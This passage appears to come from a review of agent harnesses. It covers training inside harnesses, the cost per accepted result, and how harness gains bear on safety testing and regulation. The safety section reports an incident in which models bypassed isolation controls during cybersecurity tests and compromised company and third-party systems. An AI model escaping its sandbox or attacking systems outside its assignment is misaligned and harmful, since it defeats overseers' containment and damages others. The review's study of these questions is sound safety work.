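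This seems to reverse the findings on travel planning, where training was the better remedy for bad content, but the agents in the two cases lacked different things. The starting harness split the airline policy into separate documents and put the baggage allowance only in the one about bookings, so an agent changing an existing booking often didn't see it. Of the 15 airline tasks the agent had never solved, 14 depended on information split up in this way. A rule can supply a missing fact at once. In travel planning, the model could look up what it needed but used it badly, and training helped more.

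New rules can also make training more effective. GRPO learns nothing from a task if every run gets the same reward, so a rule helps when it turns constant failure into occasional success. In the first airline round, the rules cut the number of practice tasks that the agent failed on all four attempts from 71 to 42. The number didn't fall in the other three rounds of rule-writing, so this benefit may depend on having a serious gap to fix.

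With both changes, the 12-billion-weight model scored close to three much stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 scored 84% to 87% in retail and 77% to 81% in airline, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But the stronger models ran with low reasoning effort and in the starting harness, which had misplaced baggage rules, so they would probably have scored higher in airline with the repaired harness.

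## What happens when a model is trained inside a harness?

The customer-service agent did best with both new harness rules and new model weights, so it still needed the harness after training. Developers can also use distillation, in which a model learns from runs made with a harness and then works without it. If the benefit remains, the model has internalised it. The adapter that Tian and colleagues trained for their 9B travel planner is a simple example, as it worked about as well as the improved harness. In reinforcement learning inside a harness, the harness stays in place, and the model receives rewards for the results it achieves there.

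### A model that learns from itself in a harness

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, trained Qwen3-8B by a method they call On-Policy Harness Self-Distillation. "On-policy" means that the model learns from its own current answers. For predicting criminal charges, each training step works like this:

1. The model answers a question without any help.
2. The same model works on the question in a harness. The harness retrieves five similar cases with known charges, and the model drafts an answer. The harness then retrieves five cases with the drafted charge and five with other charges.
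3. A frozen copy of the original model receives the question, the draft and the second set of cases. It goes through the unaided answer from step 1 and computes the probability of every possible next token at each point.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that its own probabilities, computed from the question alone, move closer to those of the copy.

If $x$ is the question, $C$ the material from the harness and $\hat y$ the unaided answer, training minimises the average of

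$$\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid C, \hat y_{<n})\,\|\,p_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big),$$

where KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The model gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. For mathematics, the harness has the model turn a correct solution into a short plan, and the copy sees the plan.

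| Version of Qwen3-8B | Criminal charges (F1) | Types of chemical reaction (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.3 | 30.1 |
| Untrained, in the harness | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Trained with GRPO | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| Self-distilled from correct answers | 64.3 | 88.0 |
| Self-distilled from the harness | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| The same, with the harness put back | 68.4 | 83.6 |

GRPO also beat the untrained model in the harness on both tests, even though it never used the harness. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the 10,000 labelled training examples. The lead over self-distillation from correct answers is a fairer measure of what the harness added. That lead is 5.3 points for criminal charges and 2.8 for chemical reactions. All the trained scores are somewhat too high, because Zhao and colleagues report each method's best result on the test tasks.

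The model learned the harness's way of reasoning, but not the contents of its database. GPT-4o checked samples of 40 answers for references to specific past cases. For criminal charges, the share that had them rose from 7.5% early in training to 97.5% late, even though the model had no cases to look up. This could be risky in real legal work, because the model may invent the cases it cites.

Putting the harness back lowered the score by 1.1 points for criminal charges and 7.2 points for chemical reactions. It made almost no difference in competition mathematics (69.1% with the harness and 69.5% without, counting problems solved at least once in eight attempts). One legal case shows how a harness can mislead a model. A man with heart disease died after a fight, and the correct charge was negligent homicide. Without the harness, the trained model weighed this charge against intentional injury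 and named both. With the harness, it named only intentional injury, after seeing five similar cases that all involved that charge. The cases meant to suggest alternatives concerned unrelated crimes such as trespass and theft.

### Learning from tools that will disappear

Many harnesses also supply special tools, and a model trained on runs with those tools may keep calling them after they are gone. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by turning the harness's guidance into corrections. The student model, Qwen3.5-9B, works with only a shell. Before the shell executes each response, GPT-5.6 Sol reviews it using private notes adapted from a specialised harness. It passes the response or makes the smallest correction the notes call for, using only actions the student can take. For example, if the student tries to finish too early, the reviewer can replace that response with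 code that checks the work. The student then trains on the approved responses.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Ingredients of a chemical reaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shell only | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, specialised harness | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained for each domain, shell only | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |
| Trained on all three domains, shell only | 47.0% | 39.3% | 21.0% | 35.8% |

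Each score comes from a single run on 100 tasks, or on 56 groups of three tasks in AppWorld. The 2.6-point average lead over the specialised harness is too small to mean much, but the 21-point gain over the untrained model is large. The models trained for each domain also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens than the untrained model did in the specialised harnesses.

On the chemistry test, training recovered only about 70% of the gain from the harness, which also supplied knowledge about reactions. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can internalise procedures more easily than deep domain knowledge.

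They also compared different sources of training runs on the chemistry test, where the untrained model scored 12%:

| Source of the training runs | Success rate of those runs | Trained model, shell only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a shell | 52.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the specialised harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Qwen in the specialised harness | 39.4% | 12% |
| Qwen with a reviewer that had no notes | 44.2% | 11% |
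| Qwen with a reviewer that had the answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Qwen with a reviewer that had the harness's notes | 59.4% | 30% |

The second row shows the harm done by a mismatch between the training and test harnesses. The trained model kept calling tools that no longer existed, and many of its runs used up their turns that way. The table also shows that the student did not simply copy a stronger model, because the same reviewer did not help without the notes. Even a reviewer that knew the answers helped little, probably because its corrections led straight to the answer without showing a method the student could repeat.

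*PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with a harness that puts temporary written hints in the prompt. A separate model adds hints for tasks on which the agent rarely succeeds, revises them as the agent's mistakes change, and removes them once it succeeds reliably. After training, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B no longer needed the hints in the text game ALFWorld, scoring 80.7% without them and 79.1% with them. The hints did help during training, since the same training without these changing hints gave 73.6%.

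Internalisation can take time, though. In a smaller experiment on two games, Shi and colleagues trained the model with fixed hints for only 50 steps. It then scored 23.0% without the hints and 34.4% with them.

### Rewards in a harness that stays

To train a model in an existing product such as Claude Code, researchers can leave the harness unchanged and put a small program between it and the model. The program records the exact tokens the model produces, because the harness may later shorten or rewrite the history. When the run ends, a test suite checks the patch, and the result determines the reward.

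*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,699 bug repairs, separately in each of three harnesses. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B on 293 tasks in each of four harnesses. The table gives each model's scores on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it was trained in.

| Source | Harness | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
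|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | OpenHands SDK | 64.0% | 70.4% | 6.4 |
| Du and colleagues | Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 5.8 |
| Du and colleagues | OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 9.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

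In both studies, the largest gain came in the harness where the model had done worst. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain in Codex to its unfamiliar tools and patch format, which the Qwen model had to learn. Qwen Code, which Qwen's own developers built, already suited the model, and training raised its score there by only three tasks out of 500. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because Pi started at about the same level as Qwen Code and gained ten times as much.

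A harness can be a poor choice even if a model gains a lot from training in it. After training in Codex, the 4B model still scored lower than the untrained model did in any of the other three harnesses. Moving the untrained model from Codex to Qwen Code would have added 30.8 points.

Du and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8. They report each run's peak score on the benchmark, so the gains are probably slightly overstated.

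### Does the gain carry over to another harness?

Du and colleagues also tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model another team had trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It beat its starting model by 3.4 points in Claude Code, the harness its developers had used to report results, and by 4.2 points in OpenCode. In OpenHands SDK, it scored 0.4 points lower than the starting model. The researchers couldn't isolate why the gain carried over to OpenCode but not to OpenHands SDK.

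Training in several harnesses might teach a model skills that work in all of them. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested this with Qwen3-8B and recorded runs from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They used GRPO, which favours runs with a positive advantage

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon},$$

where $r$ is the run's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in its group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

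When a model is trained in several harnesses, what it learns depends on which runs are grouped together. Suppose every attempt to fix a bug succeeds in OpenHands and fails in Aider. If each group contains runs from only one harness, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these attempts. If a group contains runs from both, the model learns to imitate the OpenHands runs and avoid the Aider ones.

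Scores rose by an average of 0.48 points across the four training harnesses with separate groups and 0.77 with mixed groups. In a minimal ReAct harness that the model hadn't trained in, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13, neither statistically significant. Average scores in the best and worst training harnesses differed by 7.13 points, far more than training changed them.

This is weak evidence against training on several harnesses. The model solved only 2% to 9% of the tasks, and it learned from old recorded runs instead of fresh ones. It improved so little in the training harnesses that there was hardly any gain to transfer. Le and colleagues also had no model trained in just one harness for comparison.

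*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds harnesses from interchangeable parts and trains models on a small, balanced selection of them. With three edit formats and three ways of shortening the history, for instance, three of the nine possible harnesses would be enough to include every option once. The trained models did better in new combinations of parts, and they did better in outside harnesses than models trained in a single complex harness. The way the training harnesses vary may therefore matter more than their number.

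A mismatch can also arise when developers add a component after training. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen model to run a simulated delivery business and then gave it different memory systems. They trained one version with ordinary GRPO and the other with SUPO, in which the model summarises its history every eight actions and continues from the summary. The table shows hourly profit in a ReAct loop.

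| Memory during the test | Untrained | GRPO | SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple history | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| OpenClaw | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

Adding any of the three memory systems lowered profit for the model trained with GRPO and raised it for the model trained with SUPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GRPO model had adapted to its original prompt format, while the SUPO model had learned to work from condensed notes. The result comes from one small model in one simulation, but it suggests that an agent that will use a memory system should be trained with a similar one.

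### Does training absorb the harness?

Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that post-training for coding agents replaces the structure that developers used to build by hand. This absorption hypothesis would explain why strong models gained so little from search rules and extra agents in their machine-learning competitions. But they compared different finished models, not one model before and after training, so they can't show that training was the cause.

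The distillation results are more direct evidence. Ye and colleagues identified 28 behaviours, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it, that the untrained model showed on certain tasks only in the specialised harness. After training, the model showed them without the harness in an average of 82% of those cases. Rewards alone can also teach such habits. As Du and colleagues trained an agent in OpenHands SDK, the share of runs in which it reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. A harness that forces the agent to review its edits would add little to that model.

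Other results look like absorption but have a different cause. The 4B model in Codex mostly learned to operate the harness, so it needs the harness as much as before. The delivery agent stopped benefiting from added memory after GRPO, but the SUPO version benefited from it, so the GRPO agent hadn't learned to do without memory. Showing absorption therefore requires both a smaller gain from the component after training and a score that stays high when the component is removed.

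Training can even make part of a harness more valuable. Further training may be why the finished DeepSeek V4 models gained more from a shell than their preview versions did. The evidence supports a narrower hypothesis, that training can teach a model to perform a harness's procedures itself when it can carry them out with its remaining tools.

### What weights can't replace

Zhao and colleagues propose a test for whether a harness is suitable for distillation. Developers remove the information that the harness supplies and measure how much of the harness's benefit remains. If most of it remains, the harness mainly helps the model organise its reasoning, which training can probably reproduce. If the benefit disappears, the model needs the information that was removed.

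Training can't supply today's weather or the result of a program that hasn't run yet. It can only teach a model when to look something up and how to use the answer. Training also can't supply state that outlasts the context window, such as yesterday's order, so that still needs external memory. Ye and colleagues also note that their method can't fully reproduce context management, because the harness does this outside the model's responses.

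Permissions also have to stay outside the model because training can teach an agent to ask before it deletes a file, but can't guarantee that it always will. One of Ye and colleagues' specialised harnesses had a rule against repeating failed calls. On 31 tasks, the untrained model followed the rule only when it ran in that harness. After training, the model followed it on 22 of those tasks without the harness. That rate is good enough for a rule that saves time, but a limit on payments or access to private data has to hold on every run.

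## When is a harness cheaper than a better model?

A team that can't train its own model can choose between a stronger model and a cheaper one with a harness. The price of a single run is a poor guide to this choice because the team has to repeat failed runs.

### Cost per accepted result

If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a team that keeps trying until it succeeds needs $1/p$ attempts on average and spends $c/p$. Checking each attempt adds a cost $v$. Building and maintaining the harness adds a fixed cost $F$, which the team can spread over all $N$ results it accepts. The full cost per accepted result is then

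$$\frac{c+v}{p} + \frac{F}{N}.$$

The formula assumes that the checks catch every failure. If they don't, some accepted results are wrong, and the damage they cause can cost more than everything in the formula.

It also treats all tasks as equally hard. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 50%, which implies two attempts per task, but completing all of them takes an average of 5.6 attempts per task.

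VentureBeat tested models by planting five kinds of bug in a real program of about 8,400 lines and giving each model three attempts at each kind, according to playtech.ro's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*.

| Model | Attempts passed, of 15 | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
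| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

DeepSeek's low cost of 25 cents per accepted result mostly reflects easy repairs, because three of its four passes were on the easiest bug, which every model fixed every time. No model fixed the hardest bug, in which two errors masked each other, so that bug has no cost per accepted result. METR (2026) makes the same point about comparing agents by the spending each needs to reach a fixed score, which is finite only if the agent can reach that score.

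### A break-even example

Suppose a company has three options for a routine job, and a good test suite makes checking almost free.

| Option | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, ordinary harness | $2.00 | 80% | $2.50 |
| Weak model, ordinary harness | $0.30 | 10% | $3.00 |
| Weak model, new harness | $0.60 | 50% | $1.20 |

In the ordinary harness, each attempt by the weak model costs 85% less than one by the strong model, but each accepted result costs more. The new harness doubles the weak model's cost per attempt but lowers its cost per accepted result to $1.30 less than the strong model's. If the new harness costs $5,000 to build, the savings cover that after about 3,850 accepted results.

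Upkeep delays the break-even point. If it costs $500 a month and the company needs 1,000 results a month, the harness saves a net $800 a month and breaks even after a little over six months. If the strong model's price halves in the meantime, its results cost $1.25 each. The harness then saves only $50 a month before upkeep, so it never pays for itself.

Price changes of this size are common. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports such a change for two OpenAI models. A cut can also favour the harness if it applies mainly to the weaker model. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* announces an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna and only 20% for the more expensive GPT-5.6 Terra.

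Human checking favours the strong model because the weak model needs two checks per result and the strong one needs 1.25. If a person spends $2 worth of time checking each attempt, a result costs $5.00 with the strong model and $5.20 with the weak one, before the cost of building the harness.

### The same service, with and without extra checks

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) measured these costs on one programming task. Agents had to build a service that lets shoppers search for products and place orders through another company system. Half of the agents got only a detailed brief. The other half also got what Jain calls a behavioral harness: machine-readable specifications with examples, and tests that the agent could run while it worked. The agents with GPT-6 Sol already ran in Codex, so their results compare an ordinary harness with and without these additions. Jain accepted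 a service only if it passed all 178 tests in a suite that the agents never saw.

GPT-6 Sol passed in all ten runs with or without the additions, which raised its average cost from $0.406 to $2.679 and its time from about 7 minutes to 20. Token use rose by a factor of 10.5. Cost rose less, probably because much of the extra input was repeated text, for which OpenAI charges 90% less.

The cheaper GPT-6 Luna passed 3 of 10 runs without the additions and all 10 with them, at $0.273 per run, a third less than Sol cost on its own. The improvement is too large to be chance, but ten passes don't prove perfect reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 74% would pass all ten runs 5% of the time. Even with a 74% success rate, Luna would cost about $0.37 per success, counting failed runs, which is slightly less than Sol.

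The failed services were close to correct. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary by an AI agent called Foma on the experiment, notes that each passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. Typical mistakes were returning the wrong error code after a timeout or adding an unexpected header to a message. Luna could evidently build the service, and the specifications and tests elicited that ability consistently.

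Luna's low price per run doesn't include the time needed to write the specifications and tests. The saving over Sol is 13 cents per service, so it would take about 750 accepted services to recover the cost of one hour of an engineer's time at $100. Since no team builds the same service that many times, the harness would save money only if it could be reused for many different services or if the team needed the specifications anyway.

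Another option is to run Luna without the additions and retry until a service is accepted, which takes an average of 3.3 attempts. This would be the cheapest option if an attempt cost less than about 8 cents, but only for a team that already has tests good enough to reject the failures.

The experiment covers one new service built from an unusually detailed brief, with ten runs per condition and low reasoning effort. It also can't separate the effect of the specifications from that of the tests. Jain founded Specmatic, a company that makes tools for this kind of specification, but he reports that the result with Sol contradicted his expectations. He had expected the harness to save tokens, but token use rose with both models. *Fragments* (2026), a July post on Martin Fowler's website, does report token savings from practice.

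For a model like Sol, Jain recommends running the tests once at the end, though he hasn't measured this setup. Foma suggests running a model several times without any additions before deciding whether to build them. These runs cost little, and if the model already passes every time, additions can't make it more reliable.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A harness can also be compared with the training that would produce the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

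1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation $C$.
2. Measure its score with the improvement, such as a new harness.
3. Estimate the training computation $C'$ that a model would need to reach the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

A gain of 5 means the improvement raises the score on that test as much as five times the training computation would. Davidson and colleagues relied on published scores and ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. If a small model with the improvement beats a larger one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training computation to the smaller model's.

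One of their estimates is for LATS, an agent that searches through many possible solutions to a problem. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, its gain over showing the model a few examples was more than 10, but it also cost about 80 times as much to run.

These two numbers measure different expenses. A developer pays for training once, while users pay the running cost on every problem. A model trained efficiently with ten times the computation has only about three times as many weights, so it would cost roughly three times as much to run. For anyone who could buy that larger model, LATS would be a very expensive substitute. It made more sense as a way to reach performance that no available model offered.

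The LATS estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Gundlach and colleagues cite it but measure newer harnesses by the cost of reaching a given accuracy, which they found differed by up to a hundredfold. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a more recent compute-equivalent estimate, also about tenfold, for early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. That gain came from training, so it doesn't update the LATS figure.

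A single number for a harness's gain is especially misleading when the harness helps some models and harms others, as Gundlach and colleagues found on GAIA. If a harness is worth ten times the training computation for one model but makes another perform like a model trained with a tenth of the computation, the geometric mean of the two gains is 1, the same as for a harness that has no effect on either model.

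The measure can also fail for a single model. A weather tool, for example, has no finite compute-equivalent gain, because no amount of training could replace it. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in their individual estimates. They also note that many gains apply only to a narrow type of task, while more training usually helps with many types.

### When a new model arrives

A harness may have to pay for itself before the next model makes it obsolete. The mathematics harness Danus dates from July 2026, and its replacement, Pharos, from September. Liu reports that the developers rebuilt even the memory search and the way the system writes papers. If the harness in the break-even example lasted only two months, the company would need about 2,300 results a month to recover its costs.

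Keeping an old component can be more expensive than replacing it. Based on Jain's experiment, a team that built his additions for Luna and kept them after switching to Sol would pay $2.68 per service for a result it could have had for $0.41.

Changing models can also change which finished harness is the best value. In *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, the software company Runta tested 22 coding harnesses with five models on 62 tasks, running every combination four times. The best-value harness was different for each model, and the most expensive harness cost 1.8 to 5 times as much per task as the cheapest.

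Coding agents have made new harnesses cheap to write, but *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) argues that trusting and maintaining the code is still expensive. Parts such as permissions and sandboxing are hard to get right and costly to audit. Wang and Akella propose letting an agent write its own rules, such as when to compact its history, while a separate program proves that each rule meets set requirements before the harness loads it. This could reduce the work of adapting a harness to each model, although people would still have to write the requirements.

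### Strong models that build harnesses for weak ones

A company could also pay for a strong model once, to build a harness, and then use a cheap model for the daily work. In August 2026, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues) tested this on 3,900 questions about what people in short scenarios believe or want. The strong model saw a sample of 195 questions with answers, wrote a harness for GPT-5.4-mini, and revised it after tests on the sample.

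| Model and harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 48.8% |
| The stronger GPT-5.4 alone | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of 57 harnesses built by models | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best of those harnesses | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, harness designed by people | 93.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with each of the 57 harnesses than it did alone. Its average score depended heavily on which model built the harness, ranging from 56.3% for Grok-0.1 to 87.5% for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.4-mini built its own harness, it averaged 68.1%, which was higher than GPT-5.4 scored alone.

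However, much of the gain came from bypassing the weak model. In the best harness, ordinary code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. A harness written by Claude Opus 4.7 never called it and still scored 87.9%, so the strong model had in effect written a program that replaced the weak one. Many of the questions depend on whether a character saw something change, which a program can often work out from the wording. Such a program costs very little to run, but it works only on tasks with similarly regular rules. On questions that nest beliefs four levels deep (what one character thinks another believes, and so on), accuracy with the best harnesses fell to 70%.

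The method was also less useful for a stronger model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from one of the four question sets. In 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set, the harness lowered the model's score. A team would therefore need to test the harness on each type of task and leave it out where the model does better alone.

Where the method works, it greatly reduces the fixed cost. One of the more expensive automatic searches in Evo-Bench cost just over $500. If the harness in the break-even example cost $500 instead of $5,000, it would pay for itself after about 385 results, excluding upkeep. Qian and colleagues suggest building two or three harnesses and keeping the one that scores highest on the sample, because repeated builds with the same model sometimes differed by as much as 20 points. Extra rounds of testing on the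 sample didn't reliably help, but more reasoning by the model building the harness did. With Claude Opus 4.7, the average score rose from 71.1% at low reasoning effort to 85.6% at the highest setting tested, so it is worth paying for a strong model for the one-off job of building the harness.

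## What do harness gains mean for safety testing?

A company can have a strong model build a harness for a cheap one, and so can someone who wants to misuse the cheap model. Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, but they can only test it with the harnesses that exist at the time. The model's weights may stay the same for years while people keep building better harnesses.

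### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

A capability test measures $J(M, H_{\text{test}})$, the success rate of model $M$ in the tester's harness. For safety, what matters is the highest success rate that anyone could reach with any harness, and

$$J(M, H_{\text{test}}) \leq \max_H J(M, H).$$

A model that succeeds at a task has the ability to do it, but one that fails might succeed in a different harness. The difference between what a model can do and what it does in a given harness is called the elicitation gap, and a trivial fault can make it large. For example, without a limit on output length, GPT-5.6 Sol got less than half of its potential score on BrowseComp-Plus. A tester who had stopped at the first harness would have badly underestimated the model. A model's true success rate in any harness is a lower bound on its ability, but luck or contamination can still make a measured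 score too high.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives an early estimate of the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness with two shells, an edit tool and a limit of 50 messages. The best public harness known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Such harnesses typically used more computation on each task or had prompts written for the benchmark, such as instructions for isolating a bug and writing tests.

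Pimpale and colleagues also forecast January 2026 scores in two ways, one based on their simple harness and one that included the best public results. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were 54% and 87%. The gap was smaller for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (55% and 66%), probably because far less work had gone into raising scores on it. A narrow gap may therefore mean that few people have looked for a better harness yet.

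These figures are now outdated. Even in mini-SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, beat both the low forecast and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best public score.

### What published studies leave out

Academic studies are often an even weaker guide to what AI can do, because many test older models and give few details of the setup. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to extract data from 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. Readable full text was available for 4,766 of them.

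Gringras and Salahshoor compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The size of this lag is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed those tests took place 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that did give a date, the median lag was only 3.52 points.

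The missing details matter more for judging elicitation. Of 3,052 papers for which the researchers could determine the relevant settings, only 36 reported all of them. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

Small shortfalls in a setup can compound. Nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance would together preserve only 63% if their effects were independent. Real settings interact, though, so a good harness may compensate for a poor prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model or a better harness.

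### Do harnesses change behaviour too?

Safety tests also measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it flatters users or gives biased answers. A new harness can make such behaviour better or worse, so these tests, unlike capability tests, don't give a lower bound.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored responses from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and in three harnesses. A ReAct loop and a multi-agent harness each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which Gringras had decided in advance to treat as no change. A map-reduce harness, which splits a question among subagents and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

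The map-reduce harness usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the questions to the subagents. On otherwise identical items, open-ended questions gave scores 4.8 points higher for bias and 19.6 points higher for sycophancy than multiple-choice questions did. Part of this difference may come from grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones. Since open-ended questions gave higher scores on these two tests, the format change alone can't explain why map-reduce lowered the average. The harness may have lost information when it converted the open answers back into a choice.

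When Gringras kept the format fixed and gave three subagents the whole question, the harness made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 772 out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open-ended questions, they scored 837 with the harness and 843 without it.

The averages hide large differences between models, though. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence that a given harness will have little effect on a given model.

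Gringras tested answers to questions, but harnesses may matter much more when an agent can act. Gertler and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised some company and third-party systems. OpenAI then developed a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its assignment. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could be more than 100 times lower with the production harness and system prompt than in the research setup. This is one developer's result on one test, and it doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the system prompt. Still, it is a good reason to test behaviour in the harness that people will use, and capability in the strongest harness available.

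### How developers and laws treat later gains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing for dangerous abilities using the model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's abilities. The framework also covers new agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, and major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. A new harness from OpenAI could therefore require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same. For harnesses built by others, OpenAI promises only to monitor new techniques and reassess as needed.

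In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still applied the framework's thresholds to the company's upcoming Astra model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework and was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after the July incident. Testing a strong model with few safeguards is risky, so the test harness needs reliable isolation.

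Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, including evidence about their capabilities. Older models therefore come up for review as harnesses improve, although the commitment doesn't specify which harness to test them in.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model without stronger safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. Such a safety margin should cover any gains people might make before the next test. Suppose a score of 60% on some test would call for stronger safeguards, and a better harness could add 15 points within six months. The developer should then act at 45%. Those 15 points are hard to estimate, since harness gains range from nothing to more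 than 50 points.

According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the UK AI Security Institute also treats any benchmark result as a snapshot and looks for trends across models and testing methods. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes developers' own frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Some laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, to decide which models need closer scrutiny. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets its main threshold at $10^{25}$ operations. Suppose training a model took $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and someone builds a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on hacking tasks. With the harness, the model performs those tasks like one trained with $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, but its own training compute is unchanged, so it stays below the threshold.

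Training compute still has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and using it doesn't require agreement on a test. It is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is in a particular harness. The EU AI Act also allows regulators to classify a model on other grounds, including its capabilities.

### Do released models have large untapped abilities?

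The right safety margin depends on the size of the overhang, meaning the ability a released model has that current harnesses don't bring out. People who expect a large overhang argue that safety testers can't be better at using a model than all the engineers who will work with it over the next several years. Developers are also racing to release models, which leaves little time to explore each one. And since even an hour of work on prompts can bring large improvements, a few weeks of testing are unlikely to find everything.

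Sceptics reply that testers have already tried improving their harnesses, with modest results. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested, and METR later found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own harnesses. The sceptics think testers have gained less from such work than they would have from waiting about six months for better-trained models. The other side answers that METR doesn't build coding products for a living, and that its tasks resemble standard benchmarks, on which a better product may not help much.

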